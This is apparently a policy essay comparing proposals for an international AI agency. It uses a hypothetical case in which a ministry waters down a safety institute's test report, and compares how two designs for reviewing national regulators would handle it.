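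*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would help the world "capture AI's benefits while reducing its risks". The first half of that aim could easily become a promotional mandate. The agency would support common testing standards and help governments build up their regulators, and it could give the Network of AI institutes a permanent home. The proposed tasks do not include reviewing national regulators. If governments later added that task, the agency would be reviewing officials it had trained, as the IAEA's safety department does now.

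Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed an international body several times this year. Kalak's *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit* (2026) reports that he called for an "IAEA for AI" at the New Delhi summit. In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supported a body led by the United States, with China as a member. Its reported tasks were to develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. They do not include spreading AI or judging regulators. The more obvious conflict is that OpenAI has been proposing the design of a body that would help to oversee it. Chesterman and Hall, who criticise a version that Altman published in July, want companies to take part in the discussion without setting its terms.

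*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) comes closest to describing a body with safety as its sole aim. The European Union would lead its creation, and its core mission would be to prevent catastrophes from artificial general intelligence, so it would have no promotional duty. But Bayer wants the mandate to be narrow and does not intend the body to replace national regulation, so reviewing whether a regulator is too close to industry could easily fall outside its work.

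*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools from the IAEA's safeguards department for possible use in checking compliance with AI agreements. These tools help inspectors find out what a country is doing with its nuclear material, but a reviewer of regulators has to find out why officials made a decision. The IRRS is a closer model for that work, despite its weaknesses. Because the paper is about the tools, it does not settle whether an AI body should promote the technology or who should judge national regulators.

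### One institute under two designs

The choice of design could matter a lot. Suppose an AI institute belongs to a ministry of digital industry, and the minister can hold any of its reports for 60 days before publication. The minister is also negotiating with a developer that may build a €4 billion data centre in the country.

The institute tests the developer's new model, and its staff defeat the safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. The draft report gives that figure, then spends six weeks at the ministry. The published version says only that the safeguards held in most attempts, which is true but hides a serious weakness.

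Two kinds of reviewer now examine the institute. One is a protected unit inside an organisation that also promotes AI, and it works by invitation. The other operates under a separate treaty with rules like those of the bribery group. Both require that an institute can publish its results without approval from anyone who promotes AI.

| Stage | Protected unit | Separate treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The host may leave out the ministry | The treaty includes the ministry |
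| Reviewers | The unit's head chooses them | Two other countries choose them |
| Wording | The unit's head decides | All parties except the host must agree |
| Publication | The host decides | Automatic |
| Follow-up | The host must request it | Automatic after a year |

Suppose the minister invites the protected unit but excludes the ministry from the review. The reviewers can read the institute's rules and compare the draft with the published report. They find that the 60-day rule breaks the standard and say so bluntly, because no government can make them soften their findings. But they cannot read the ministry's letters to the developer, so they don't learn why the figure disappeared. The minister keeps their report private, and the public never hears about the 30 failures.

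The treaty's reviewers read the letters, which show that an official removed the figure to avoid disrupting the data centre talks. In their draft, they call this interference. Several other governments have similar rules at home and are trying to attract the same developer, so they insist on a milder phrase about a possible conflict of interest. But the published report still includes the figure, the six-week delay and the official's letter, so a journalist can work out what happened.

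In this case, the treaty gives the public more, despite its weaker language. The protected unit would probably do better under a more open minister who included the ministry in the review and published the report, since nobody could weaken its conclusion. Its success therefore depends on the minister, who has the conflict of interest. The unit could refuse any invitation that left out the ministry or kept the report private, but then this minister would probably not invite it.
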